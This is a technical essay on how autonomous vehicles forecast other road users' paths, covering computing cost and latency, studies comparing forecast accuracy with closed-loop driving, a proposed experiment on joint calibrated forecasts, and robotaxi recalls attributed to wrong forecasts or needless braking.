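Using a quarter of the samples takes about a quarter of the time and doubles the standard error. For a collision probability of 1%, going from 20,000 to 5,000 random draws raises the standard error from 7% to 14% of the true value. Reducing the number of modes (possible futures) saves much less time if the network produces them all in one pass. Duan's small copy took 14.6 ms for six modes and 13.4 ms for one.

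Analytic collision checks, such as the method with three circles per car, are much faster than sampling but overestimate the risk of close passes. A planner can therefore run the analytic check first and accept any plan whose overestimated risk is below the limit. If this check accepts 380 of the 400 plans, only the remaining 20 need sampling, which takes 16 million evaluations instead of the 320 million needed to sample all 400.

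### When the forecast is late or incomplete

Every forecast should include the time of the scan it was made from. If the scan is 300 ms old, the position forecast for one second after the scan is the position 0.7 seconds from now. A planner that treats it as the position one second from now will place a car 6 metres too far back if the car is travelling at 20 m/s. Once the planner corrects for this, the remaining error comes from what the other car's driver has done since the scan. Braking at 8 m/s² changes the position by only 0.36 metres in 0.3 seconds, but by 4 metres in a full second. The planner can therefore use the previous forecast for a few cycles if it shifts the times and widens the uncertainty.

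As a forecast ages, the time it still covers can also become too short for the car to stop. Braking from 20 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 5 seconds, so with a six-second horizon, the car has to begin braking within one second of the scan used for its latest forecast. If every accepted plan ends in a stop that the planner has already checked, the car can carry out that stop without a new forecast.

The software must also decide whether to finish late work. If each forecast takes 120 ms and a new one is due every 100 ms, finishing them all in order puts the system another 20 ms behind each cycle, which adds up to a second after five seconds. Dropping old scans and starting on the newest one keeps the delay from building up.

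Reserving enough hardware makes tasks less likely to miss their deadlines. *Isolation-aware Scheduling Framework for DNN-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving System on Tile-based Accelerators* (2026) studied chips that run driving software alongside cockpit functions, with delay limits of 80 to 100 ms. Under one scheduling method, the 99th-percentile delay for driving tasks ranged from 30 to 130 ms, depending on how much of the chip was available. The paper argues that a stable delay within the limit matters more than the lowest possible delay.

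An incomplete forecast needs different treatment depending on what is missing:

- If an agent has no forecast, the planner should assume constant velocity with a wide spread. Leaving the agent out would treat its space as empty.
- If only 40 of 64 sampled futures are ready, the planner should divide the number of collisions by 40. Dividing by 64 would understate the risk by more than a third.
- If the separate forecasts are ready but their recombination isn't, the planner can use the sum of the agents' collision probabilities as an upper limit.

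Engineers can recognise these problems in a car's logs only if the logs record when each scan was taken, when each stage started and finished, and which forecast the planner used. An outdated forecast is recognisable because its positions trail the real ones by a distance proportional to speed. A lag of 4 metres at 20 m/s and 2 metres at 10 m/s points to a delay of 200 ms. Other signs are the same forecast appearing in several cycles, a sudden change of plan when a new forecast arrives, and delays that grow with the number of agents.

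Replaying the recording on a workstation can hide the fault, since the forecast then arrives on time and the planner may choose a safe path, so the replay has to reproduce the recorded delays. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that recording all of a driving system's data takes so much computing capacity that it can disturb the software's timing. Time stamps are small enough to record in every cycle, and the car can save the full sensor data only for the seconds around a missed deadline.

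## Testing whether better forecasts give safer driving

Smaller forecast errors should make a car safer, but scores on recorded traffic can't show whether they do, because recorded vehicles follow the same paths whatever the ego vehicle does. Suppose that in a recording from the intersection, the human driver waited and car A went first. If a planner sends the ego vehicle ahead of A instead, a real driver might brake, but the recorded A keeps going and hits it. Recorded vehicles can also yield when real drivers might not. A car that slowed to let the human driver merge will slow in the replay even if the ego vehicle never signalled.

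A forecast error also matters only if it changes the plan. Suppose the ego vehicle crosses whenever A is at least 4 seconds away. If A is 8 seconds away and the forecast is 6, the ego vehicle crosses either way, so the 2-second error does no harm. If A is 3.8 seconds away and the forecast is 4.1, the 0.3-second error makes the ego vehicle pull out in front of A. A score based on the size of the error would rate the harmless forecast much worse than the dangerous one.

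In a *closed-loop test*, a simulator carries out the planner's decisions, and each new forecast starts from the situation those decisions produced. An open-loop test scores against a recording instead. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for motorway work zones, compared two driving networks in closed loop. Their overall scores differed by only 0.02, but one network made more progress and the other committed fewer infractions. An open-loop test could not have revealed that trade-off, because a recording fixes the car's progress in advance.

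### Early results from simulation

The nuPlan dataset of real driving comes with a simulator that starts from a recorded scene and runs for 15 seconds. The other vehicles either replay their recorded paths or follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule that makes a car accelerate towards a target speed and slow down as the gap ahead shrinks. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues won a nuPlan competition among 25 teams with a planner they described in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). The planner forecasts that other vehicles will keep their current velocity. It simulates 15 candidate paths (five speeds and three sideways positions) for four seconds, scores them, and makes an emergency stop if the best one would lead to a collision within two seconds.

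The table gives scores out of 100. "Match" measures how closely the planned path follows the human driver's, and the driving score comes from closed-loop tests in which the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controls the other cars.

| Planner | Match | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate paths with constant-velocity forecasts | 42 | 92 |
| The same, without forecasts | – | 86 |
| IDM alone | 38 | 77 |
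| Best existing learned planner | 64 | 72 |
| Small network that ignores all other vehicles | 86 | 54 |

The network that ignored other traffic matched the human path most closely but drove the worst. Its small errors added up, and in one example it left the road. Removing the forecasts from the winning method lowered its score by only 6 points.

These results leave open whether better forecasts would help. The learned planners in the comparison predicted the ego vehicle's own path, and the comparison included no learned forecaster of other vehicles. IDM cars are also easy to forecast because they keep to the middle of their lanes. In addition, Dauner and colleagues used a scoring rule that closely resembled the benchmark's own.

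In the same month, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) published *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, which directly compares eight forecasters, from constant velocity to large neural networks, in a simulator with dense, reactive traffic. They used a simple planner that avoids one predicted path per agent, and an advanced one, DESPOT, that plans under uncertainty. They tested each forecaster in 50 scenarios per experiment and calculated the driving score as the average of safety, speed and smoothness.

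The average error on recordings did not correlate significantly with driving performance, and with DESPOT, larger errors tended to go with better driving. But the error measured during the simulated drives correlated strongly with the driving score for both planners. The team attributes this difference to a "dynamics gap". Each forecaster changes how the ego vehicle drives, which changes how the traffic moves, and a fixed recording does not include these changes. They estimate that the gap accounts for 77.0% of the mismatch for the simple planner and 70.3% for DESPOT.

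By the same calculation, scoring several forecast paths instead of one accounts for another 70% of the mismatch with the simple planner. That brings the total to 147%, so these percentages are not parts of a whole. The direction of cause and effect is also unclear, because forecast errors can make a car drive badly, but erratic braking can also make the traffic around the car harder to forecast.

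Running time also affected the driving scores. With the DESPOT planner running in real time, constant velocity took 1 ms per forecast and scored 0.753, while the network HiVT took 24 ms and scored 0.616. When the team slowed the simulation to give the planner thirty times as long, constant velocity scored 0.761 and HiVT scored 0.753. Most of the gap had come from HiVT's slower forecasts, but even with the extra time it did not outscore constant velocity.

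### Closing the Loop

In May 2025, Bouzidi and colleagues tested newer forecasters in nuPlan. They trained full and reduced versions of three networks (MTR, Wayformer and Autobot) on four other datasets. For comparison, they added simple kinematic forecasts and an "oracle" that supplied the other agents' true recorded paths.

One planner used only each agent's most likely path, while the other planned with branches for different modes. The team chose 50 scenes, such as merges and pedestrian crossings, in which the ego vehicle and another agent were at some point due to reach the same spot within three seconds of each other. The nuPlan driving score for each scene runs from 0 to 1 and combines progress, comfort and time to collision, but an at-fault collision reduces it to 0.

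The errors in the table are for the closest of six paths, averaged over the horizon. "Instability" is how far a forecast end point moved from one time step to the next, divided by the agent's speed. The last two columns give the driving score, with the number of scenes that had a collision in brackets.

| Forecaster | Error on recordings | Error during drives | Instability | Single-path planner | Branching planner |
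|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.746 (6) | 0.881 (1) |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 0.94 m | 2.61 | 0.697 (6) | 0.818 (4) |
| MTR, reduced | 0.64 m | 0.98 m | 2.82 | 0.697 (8) | 0.850 (1) |
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 0.87 m | 3.18 | 0.654 (7) | 0.837 (3) |
| Wayformer, reduced | 0.53 m | 0.88 m | 2.70 | 0.693 (5) | 0.836 (2) |
| Autobot | 0.60 m | 1.07 m | 5.46 | 0.585 (7) | 0.790 (4) |
| Autobot, reduced | 1.20 m | 1.18 m | 6.13 | 0.580 (7) | 0.805 (2) |
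| Kinematic, one path | 3.89 m | 2.93 m | 1.08 | 0.697 (9) | – |
| Kinematic, six paths | 2.23 m | 1.52 m | 1.04 | – | 0.748 (2) |

The choice of planner made the largest difference. Switching to the branching planner raised the learned forecasters' scores by 0.12 to 0.23, whereas the best and worst of these forecasters differed by only 0.06 under that planner. The team credits the gain to the planner's use of several possible futures, but this can't be the whole reason, because the score also rose by 0.135 with the oracle, which supplies only one future. The branching planner also drove more slowly, which probably prevented some collisions.

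For the six learned forecasters used with the branching planner, accuracy on recordings was only weakly related to driving score, and the rank correlation works out at about 0.26. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists are in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. Measuring accuracy during the simulated drives instead raises it to 0.6, which fits the pattern that Tran and colleagues found, though six forecasters are too few to establish either figure. The branching planner drove about equally well with average forecast errors of up to 1.3 metres during the simulated drives.

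Fifty scenes are also too few to rank the forecasters by safety. With the branching planner, the reduced MTR had one collision and the full version had four. Even if the full version also collided in the scene where the reduced one did, the two differed in three scenes, and chance alone would make all three favor the same version a quarter of the time. With the single-path planner, the reduced MTR had the same score as the full version and two more collisions, which contradicts Bouzidi and colleagues' claim that it consistently drove better.

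Steady forecasts may help a planner that follows only one path. Autobot's forecasts jumped around the most and gave that planner its lowest scores, possibly because each jump in the most likely path forces a new plan. But Autobot also assigned the recorded paths the lowest likelihood, which could explain the low scores instead, and we can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right. Tran's team found only a weak correlation between the steadiness of forecasts and driving performance.

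The study can't show whether joint forecasts help, because all the learned models forecast each agent separately. It also used replayed traffic, so that every forecaster would be tested on the same vehicles, but replayed vehicles don't react to the automated car. Real drivers might have braked and prevented some of the six collisions that occurred when the single-path planner used the oracle's forecasts.

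### Later comparisons of accuracy and driving

Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo responded to this work in June 2025, arguing that open-loop scores can be a good guide to driving because their own model's scores and driving both improved as it grew. They added that earlier studies had compared models with different designs. The two findings are compatible, because a large increase in training can improve everything a model does, while an improvement of a few centimetres on a leaderboard may not help a planner. However, Waymo's forecasting models drove the simulated car themselves, so the result doesn't show whether better forecasts would improve the driving of a separate planner.

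In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) looked for a better way to score forecasts than displacement error. They ran one planner with three learned forecasters on 9,059 nuScenes scenes. Smaller errors were associated with slightly worse driving, with correlations of magnitude 0.34 to 0.40. This is probably because the team calculated the correlations across scenes, for one forecaster at a time. Slow, dense traffic is easy to forecast but also slow to drive through, so differences between scenes could produce the pattern by themselves.

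The alternative score rewards accuracy in simple scenes and widely spread predicted paths in critical ones. It correlated with driving performance in the right direction for all three forecasters, but the correlations were only 0.18 to 0.27. The spread measure doesn't measure whether any path is plausible, and its own correlation with driving performance was 0.61 for Autobot and −0.59 for the other two. A correlation across scenes also doesn't show which forecaster would lead to the best driving.

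*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger relation for complete driving systems, based on published results from two benchmarks. NAVSIM scores a four-second plan against recorded traffic on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. Bench2Drive has the system drive 220 short routes among simulated vehicles that react to it. Only eight systems had complete results on both benchmarks.

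| Open-loop measure | Rank correlation with the Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|
| NAVSIM overall score | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Staying on the road | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.45 |

With eight pairs of scores, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.90, and −0.4 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.45. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on the collision measure, so it barely separates them, and its low correlation doesn't mean that avoiding collisions is unimportant. Repeated runs of one system on Bench2Drive can also differ by about 5 points out of 100.

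SafeDrive's rank differed most between the two benchmarks. This cautious system ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues' data don't support their explanation that SafeDrive was penalized for driving too slowly. They used a version of the driving score that leaves out those penalties, and two systems that made less progress than SafeDrive on NAVSIM scored higher on Bench2Drive.

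The comparison covers planners and does not directly test forecasts of other vehicles. It suggests that an open-loop test is more useful if it checks a plan for collisions and progress instead of measuring its distance from a human's path. In a related set of seven systems, that distance had no significant correlation with how well the systems drove. Good results on ordinary routes may not extend to emergencies. *LaWanle* (2026) cites simulated crash tests with stopped, oncoming and crossing vehicles, in which the driving networks UniAD and VAD collided in 89% and 93% of runs.

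### Training in reactive traffic

If errors build up because a model was never trained on the results of its own mistakes, those results can be included in training. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, Yadav and Meisen (2026) trained a network to forecast the ego vehicle's path. During training, the simulated ego vehicle follows one of the forecast paths for two seconds, and the network then forecasts again from wherever the vehicle ends up. Half of the surrounding agents follow their recorded paths, and a second network moves the other half in response to the ego vehicle.

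In the tests, the car followed its most likely forecast path for six seconds and replaced it at regular intervals. These are the collision rates at a busy intersection in Frankfurt:

| Time between new forecasts | Trained on recordings only | Trained in simulation as well |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s (never replaced) | 1.43% | 1.31% |
| 2 s | 3.19% | 1.33% |
| 1 s | 10.13% | 2.08% |
| 0.5 s | 14.04% | 5.81% |

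Forecasting more often made collisions ten times as common for the network trained only on recordings, even though it should help a car respond to changes. Each forecast began from a position that earlier errors had shifted. At one-second intervals, simulation training cut the collision rate by 79.5%, and on nuScenes it cut the rate by 27.0%, from 2.74% to 2.00%.

Most of the nuScenes improvement came from simulation training with replayed traffic, which lowered the rate to 2.24%. Making half of the agents reactive lowered it by another 0.24 percentage points. The tests used replayed traffic, so learning to negotiate with others couldn't improve a car's score. The tests also had no separate planner. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026), which trains and tests forecasts of the ego vehicle's path in a similar way, notes that no existing benchmark tests forecasts with several modes under repeated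 replanning.

### Are simulated drivers realistic enough?

In simulation, replayed vehicles never give way, whereas Dauner and colleagues consider nuPlan's IDM cars unrealistically passive, which would let a planner drive too aggressively without penalty. The human driver's recorded path scored 94 among replayed vehicles but 80 among IDM cars, because it no longer matched the surrounding traffic.

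Rahmani and colleagues add that rule-based models reproduce overall traffic patterns but do less well at capturing how much drivers vary. Using these models in tests probably biases the results against probabilistic forecasts. If every simulated driver yields at the same gap, a single well-chosen path per agent is enough, and a forecast that allows for impatient drivers only slows the ego vehicle.

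Learned drivers can be more varied, but they have other problems. Yadav and Meisen suspect that theirs drifted or became passive over six seconds when the simulation updated them often. With updates every half second, training among fully reactive agents led to a collision rate of 3.35%, compared with 3.08% for training among replayed ones. Testing can also be circular. If the simulated drivers come from the same model as the forecasts, or from one trained on the same data, they will tend to behave as forecast, and the model's mistakes about real drivers won't show up.

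A recording does not show what another driver would have done if the ego vehicle had acted differently, so engineers can check simulated drivers' reactions only indirectly. For example, they can compare how often and how hard simulated drivers brake after a cut-in with what real drivers did after similar ones. Until such checks are routine, a result deserves more confidence if it holds in simulations with each of replayed, rule-based and learned traffic.

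### A test of joint, calibrated forecasts

None of these studies isolates the value of joint, calibrated forecasts. Comparing two separately trained forecasters wouldn't isolate it either, because they also differ in predicted paths, accuracy and speed. A better test would compare four versions derived from one joint forecaster, all with the same predicted paths. Suppose the forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 that vehicle A goes first and 0.2 that vehicle B does, while the true frequencies are 0.6 and 0.4.

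| Version | Only A enters | Only B enters | Both enter | Neither enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, uncalibrated | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate, uncalibrated | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Joint, calibrated | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate, calibrated | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The test needs all four combinations because the two properties interact. Calibrating the separate forecasts raises the predicted probability of an empty intersection from 0.16 to 0.24, although that outcome never occurs. A researcher who calibrated only separate forecasts could therefore conclude that calibration is harmful.

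The test could then run as follows:

1. Choose scenes in which at least two agents could each block the ego vehicle's path.
2. Give all four versions to the same planner, with the same computing time. The planner must use every mode, since one that follows only the most likely path would ignore most of the differences.
3. Run the simulation until two versions lead to different plans, copy the situation, and continue once with each version. Before that moment the drives are identical, so this avoids simulating the same events twice.
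4. Repeat the test with replayed, rule-based and learned drivers, using the same random numbers for each version.
5. Record collisions and their severity, progress and hard braking, and check whether the forecasts stay calibrated in the new drives.

The closest existing experiment, by Wang, removed the pairing between the ego vehicle's path and the traffic. It kept the other agents' paths together within each scene, so it didn't test impossible combinations such as A and B both entering. In the sharper of its two settings, removing the pairing also made the planner spread its weight over more traffic scenes, the equivalent of 4.66 rather than 2.53. When Wang adjusted the joint forecast to be about equally spread out, most of the difference in outcomes disappeared. A new test should therefore include a joint forecast with the same spread as the separate one. To test calibration, it should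 change only the probabilities passed to the planner, which the crowded-corridor experiment by Serfling and colleagues did not manage to do.

Two further runs, one with perfect forecasts and one with constant-velocity forecasts, would show how much room there is for improvement. In *Closing the Loop*, the branching planner had one collision in 50 scenes with perfect forecasts and between one and four with learned ones, so perfect forecasts could have prevented at most three collisions.

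The test also has to be much larger. If each version drives different scenes, it takes about 2,300 scenes per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the collision rate from 2% to 1% at the usual 5% significance level. Running all versions on the same scenes reduces that number. But if the plans differ in only 3% of scenes, as in Wang's main comparison, the outcome could change in only 69 of 2,300 scenes.

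## Crashes and recalls traced to wrong forecasts

Recalls provide the clearest public evidence of wrong forecasts on real roads. In the United States, manufacturers must report any safety defects they find, including those in driving software, to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A robotaxi company usually owns its whole fleet and often installs the corrected software before it files the report, so the report mainly serves to tell the public what went wrong.

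In four filings, companies attributed crashes to a wrong forecast of another vehicle's path. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company at the time, submitted two, and Waymo and Amazon's Zoox submitted one each.

| Company and crash date | Other vehicle | Vehicles recalled | Time from crash to fix on all vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 3 June 2022 | Speeding oncoming car | 80 | 33 days |
| Cruise, 23 March 2023 | Jointed bus | 300 | 2 days |
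| Waymo, 11 December 2023 | Pickup on tow, hit twice | 444 | 32 days |
| Zoox, 8 April 2025 | Car creeping out of a driveway | 270 | 9 days |

None of the companies has published the forecasts themselves. The checks suggested for each case are therefore inferences from short written accounts.

### Unfamiliar motion

In the Waymo case, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was driving straight along a central turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards at an angle. Part of the pickup stuck out into the next lane, where a Waymo car was approaching from behind. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the car's left front corner hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. Neither car had passengers, according to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous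 software* (2024).

The pickup's rear wheels were turned to one side, so it never swung into line behind the tow truck. Waymo blames the wrong forecast on this "persistent orientation mismatch" but doesn't describe the path its software predicted. The software may have predicted that the pickup would move along its own axis, as vehicles nearly always do. If the pickup was turned by 20 degrees and moving at 10 m/s, such a forecast would be wrong by 10 × sin 20° = 3.4 metres sideways after one second. That is about the width of a lane, so the forecast used by the planner could have shown the lane clearing.

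The car could probably have detected this error while driving, because the odd motion continued and every new scan would have shown the pickup away from its predicted position. With a stated sideways standard deviation of 0.5 metres, a 3.4-metre error gives a D² of 46, well outside the 95% ellipse, whose boundary is at 5.99. A single error of that size might be a tracking fault, but several in the same direction would show that the forecasts for this vehicle were wrong. The planner could then switch to a constant-velocity forecast based on the pickup's measured movement, which would have been nearly right here.

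A coverage check on recorded traffic would have been less likely to expose the fault. Waymo calls such a combination of vehicles "exceptionally rare", and a test set may contain no examples of it.

The second collision also shows why crashes within a fleet are not independent events. Both cars ran the same software and met the same pickup, so once the first had failed, the second was likely to fail too. If the crashes were independent, and each car had a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a towed vehicle on a given day, the chance of two particular cars both doing so that day would be one in a trillion.

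### Hidden parts

In 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit the back of a bus that had two sections connected by a joint. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the bus was pulling out of a stop in front of the car, which at first detected both sections. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section blocked the car's view of the front one. The bus then slowed down. The software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late.

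If the bus braked at 2 m/s², a forecast that it would hold its speed would be wrong by 9 metres after three seconds. The rear section was in full view throughout, and its measured speed was enough to show that the bus was slowing. A joint forecast should keep the two sections together, since one can't drive on while the other stops. But Cruise's software seems to have relied more on a guess about the hidden front section than on the measured speed of the rear, when it should have used the rear's motion to infer the front's.

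A separate check based only on the measured gap and speeds, such as time to collision or the RSS minimum gap, might have made the car brake earlier, without needing a forecast of the front section. Testing in simulation might also have exposed the fault before the crash. Cruise had introduced the fault ten weeks earlier, in a software release on 12 January 2023. It occurred only if the car detected both sections of the bus, the rear section then hid the front one completely, and the bus then slowed close to the car within a few seconds. A simulator can repeat that sequence with many different timings, but only if testers think to include a jointed bus.

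If no sensor has detected a person, the forecaster has no track from which to predict their motion. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation and reported that, according to Waymo, the child had minor injuries. A system can still allow for undetected people, for example by slowing down near parked cars outside a school.

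### Excess confidence

An empty Zoox robotaxi crashed in Las Vegas. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a fault that affected its robotaxis at speeds above 40 mph (64 km/h). If another vehicle crept out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle would keep going. The planner would then choose a path based on that forecast.

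*Amazon zoox recall robotaxi las vegas crash software fix*, a page on thevergetoday.pages.dev that is apparently a copy of a news report, adds that the robotaxi slowed and steered right, presumably to pass behind the other car. This response to the forecast moved it towards the other car, which had stopped in the shoulder lane to let it pass. The robotaxi braked hard but could no longer avoid a collision.

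Zoox published no probabilities, but a hypothetical example shows how an overconfident forecast can make a dangerous plan look safe. Suppose the forecast gives a 99.8% probability that the creeping car will pull out, and the plan to steer behind it causes a collision only if the car stops. The calculated collision probability is 0.2%, which is below a limit of 0.5%, so the plan is accepted. If three in ten such cars actually stop, the true collision probability is 30%.

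An error this large can be found with little data. If the true probability of stopping were the stated 0.002, fewer than one in a thousand sets of twenty encounters would include two or more stops. Engineers would need to check calibration separately for cars creeping out of driveways, because a check over all traffic could miss the error.

Zoox doesn't explain why the fault appeared only above 40 mph. Stopping distance may be part of the reason. With half a second of delay and braking at 8 m/s², a car needs 18 metres to stop from 30 mph and 29 metres from 40 mph, so a slower robotaxi has more chance to correct a wrong forecast. Planning with branches might also have helped, by slowing the robotaxi in its lane until the other driver's intention was clear.

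The company first stopped all its driverless cars. Two days later, after simulating the crash, it let them drive again in areas where they would stay below 40 mph, and it lifted that restriction once the new software was in place.

In Cruise's 2022 crash, the software also relied too much on one predicted outcome. A Cruise car was making an unprotected left turn, across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. An oncoming car was doing about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the software predicted that this car would turn right into the Cruise car's path, and an emergency function called the reflexive planner braked hard in the middle of the turn. The oncoming driver instead left the turn lane, went straight and hit the right rear of the Cruise car.

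The police put most of the blame on the other driver. Cruise argued that its software had faced two risks and chosen the one less likely to lead to a serious collision. Cruise could be right even if a turn was not the most likely outcome, and the crash alone doesn't show that braking was the wrong choice. Suppose that stopping leads to a crash if the other car goes straight, continuing leads to one if it turns, and the second crash would be five times as severe. Stopping then has the lower expected severity as long as the probability of a turn is above one in six.

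A check on physical limits might have lowered the predicted probability of a turn. On a corner with a radius of 10 metres, a car can go no faster than about 6.3 m/s if its sideways acceleration stays below 4 m/s². Slowing to that speed from 40 mph takes about 17 metres, even when braking at 8 m/s². If the oncoming car was still doing 40 mph within that distance of the corner, it could hardly have made the turn. Cruise gives no distances, so it is unclear whether the check would have lowered the probability in time.

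Until it had new software, Cruise barred its cars from making unprotected left turns and limited them to a smaller area. The company says the new version would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision.

### Excess caution

A forecaster can also predict danger where there is none. In March 2025, seven weeks before it reported the Las Vegas driveway fault, Zoox recalled earlier software for braking too hard. Zoox's chronology for the regulator describes two crashes in April 2024, both involving test vehicles with a safety driver. In Las Vegas, the vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside, and a motorcyclist, apparently speeding up to overtake, hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes approached fast from behind and crossed from the left side of the lane to the right. The software "incorrectly anticipated a collision"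 and braked, and the motorcycle hit the vehicle.

Needless braking can cause injuries. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) covers a fleet of 258 vehicles. The agency analysed the hard braking that Zoox's software commanded and found that the vehicles had contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, such as a motorcyclist, and three caused injuries. By comparison, the four filings about wrongly forecast paths mention no injuries, although only two state outright that there were none.

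Cruise had filed a similar recall for 1,194 vehicles in August 2024. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) gives three possible causes of unexpected braking when a vehicle or cyclist came up close behind: a wrong forecast of that road user's path, less precise sensing at close range, and a mistaken response to something ahead. The company identified eight collisions that might be related, but didn't say how many each cause accounted for. In *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), NHTSA counted ten crashes to which Cruise vehicles had contributed, four of them with injuries.

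The planner probably gave too little weight to the traffic behind the car. Suppose a cyclist alongside has a 0.2% chance of swerving into the car's path, and hard braking removes that risk but creates a 3% chance that a motorcycle close behind will hit the car. Braking is then fifteen times as likely to cause a collision as to prevent one. A planner can detect this only if it includes the motorcycle when calculating the collision probability of braking.

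Engineers could also check the collision probabilities that trigger hard braking, which, unlike crashes, is common enough to count. But braking changes what happens next, so a recording without a collision doesn't prove that the braking was unnecessary. Engineers would have to simulate the same moment without braking and find out how often the cyclist or motorcycle would have hit the car.

Zoox's two recalls also show why widening every forecast is a poor remedy for overconfidence. Forecasting a wider range of movements for the car in the driveway might have prevented the April 2025 crash, but doing the same for every cyclist riding alongside would probably cause more of the braking that Zoox had just corrected.

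### Recalls in 2026

The robotaxi recalls of 2026 mostly concern faults other than wrong forecasts. In July, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter freeway construction zones at speed. Six drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April, and seven passed between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on one day in May. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the fault to failing to recognise the construction zone and to wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards. The corrected software recognises closures better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in a construction zone. Waymo mentions no change to its forecasts of other vehicles.

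The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November. By the end of the month, it had taken its cars off freeways but had no final fix.

Waymo's other November recall is closer to a forecasting fault. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a crash in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions at an intersection, and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. As with Cruise's bus, the software had to act on something it could no longer detect. But here it had to remember an instruction, and the published account doesn't mention a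 wrong forecast of anyone's path.

Two further recalls involve hazards in the vehicle's surroundings. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 robotaxis that might not detect heavy smoke, and Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) followed an encounter with a flooded road.

Avride's 2026 recall is that year's closest counterpart to the Zoox driveway recall. Avride tests self-driving cars with a human supervisor on board, and its cars could move into the next lane without leaving enough room for a vehicle already there. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) covers 223 vehicles and gives the cause as "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". That phrase describes the car's own manoeuvres, and Avride doesn't mention a forecast of the other vehicle. The remedy was to restrict sideways movements and block lane changes when the software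 identifies a possible conflict. This suggests a planning fault, although a planner that relied on a wrong forecast could behave the same way.

### What recalls cannot show

No filing gives the rate at which forecasts are wrong. The closest is Cruise's statement that the 2022 crash was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. One event in that many turns supports 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1 in 26,000. This is a rate of crashes, and most wrong forecasts probably never cause a crash or lead to a recall.

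NHTSA's review of Cruise included 7,632 hard-braking events, which the agency selected by measures such as the rate of deceleration, whether or not the braking was appropriate. The number of false alarms is therefore unknown, so the ten crashes can't be turned into a rate of crashes per false alarm.

Outsiders also can't tell a miscalibrated probability from bad luck without seeing the forecasts. If Zoox's software had given the creeping car a 0.7 probability of pulling out, and seven in ten such cars pulled out, the forecast would have been calibrated and the fault would lie in the planner's reliance on it. Zoox's description makes this unlikely, but it includes no number that others could check.

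The number of recalls is a poor measure of how well a company forecasts, because companies and the regulator sometimes disagree about what counts as a defect. Zoox initially argued that neither of its braking faults was a defect. Cruise filed its 2024 recall at NHTSA's request while rejecting the agency's conclusion. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) on the left-turn crash states that NHTSA suggested the filing and that the company agreed "in deference to the agency's position". Recalls don't measure overall safety either. Rivers notes that Waymo, which has now recalled its entire fleet, reports 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

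A recall does not prove that the remedy worked. In December 2025 Waymo recalled software that let its cars pass stopped school buses, and reported that it had corrected every vehicle by 17 November. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified happened after that date. For the two hard-braking recalls, the agency reviewed company data that showed fewer or no such events after the updates. The four filings about wrongly forecast paths contain no comparable data, only the companies' statements that new software has corrected the fault.
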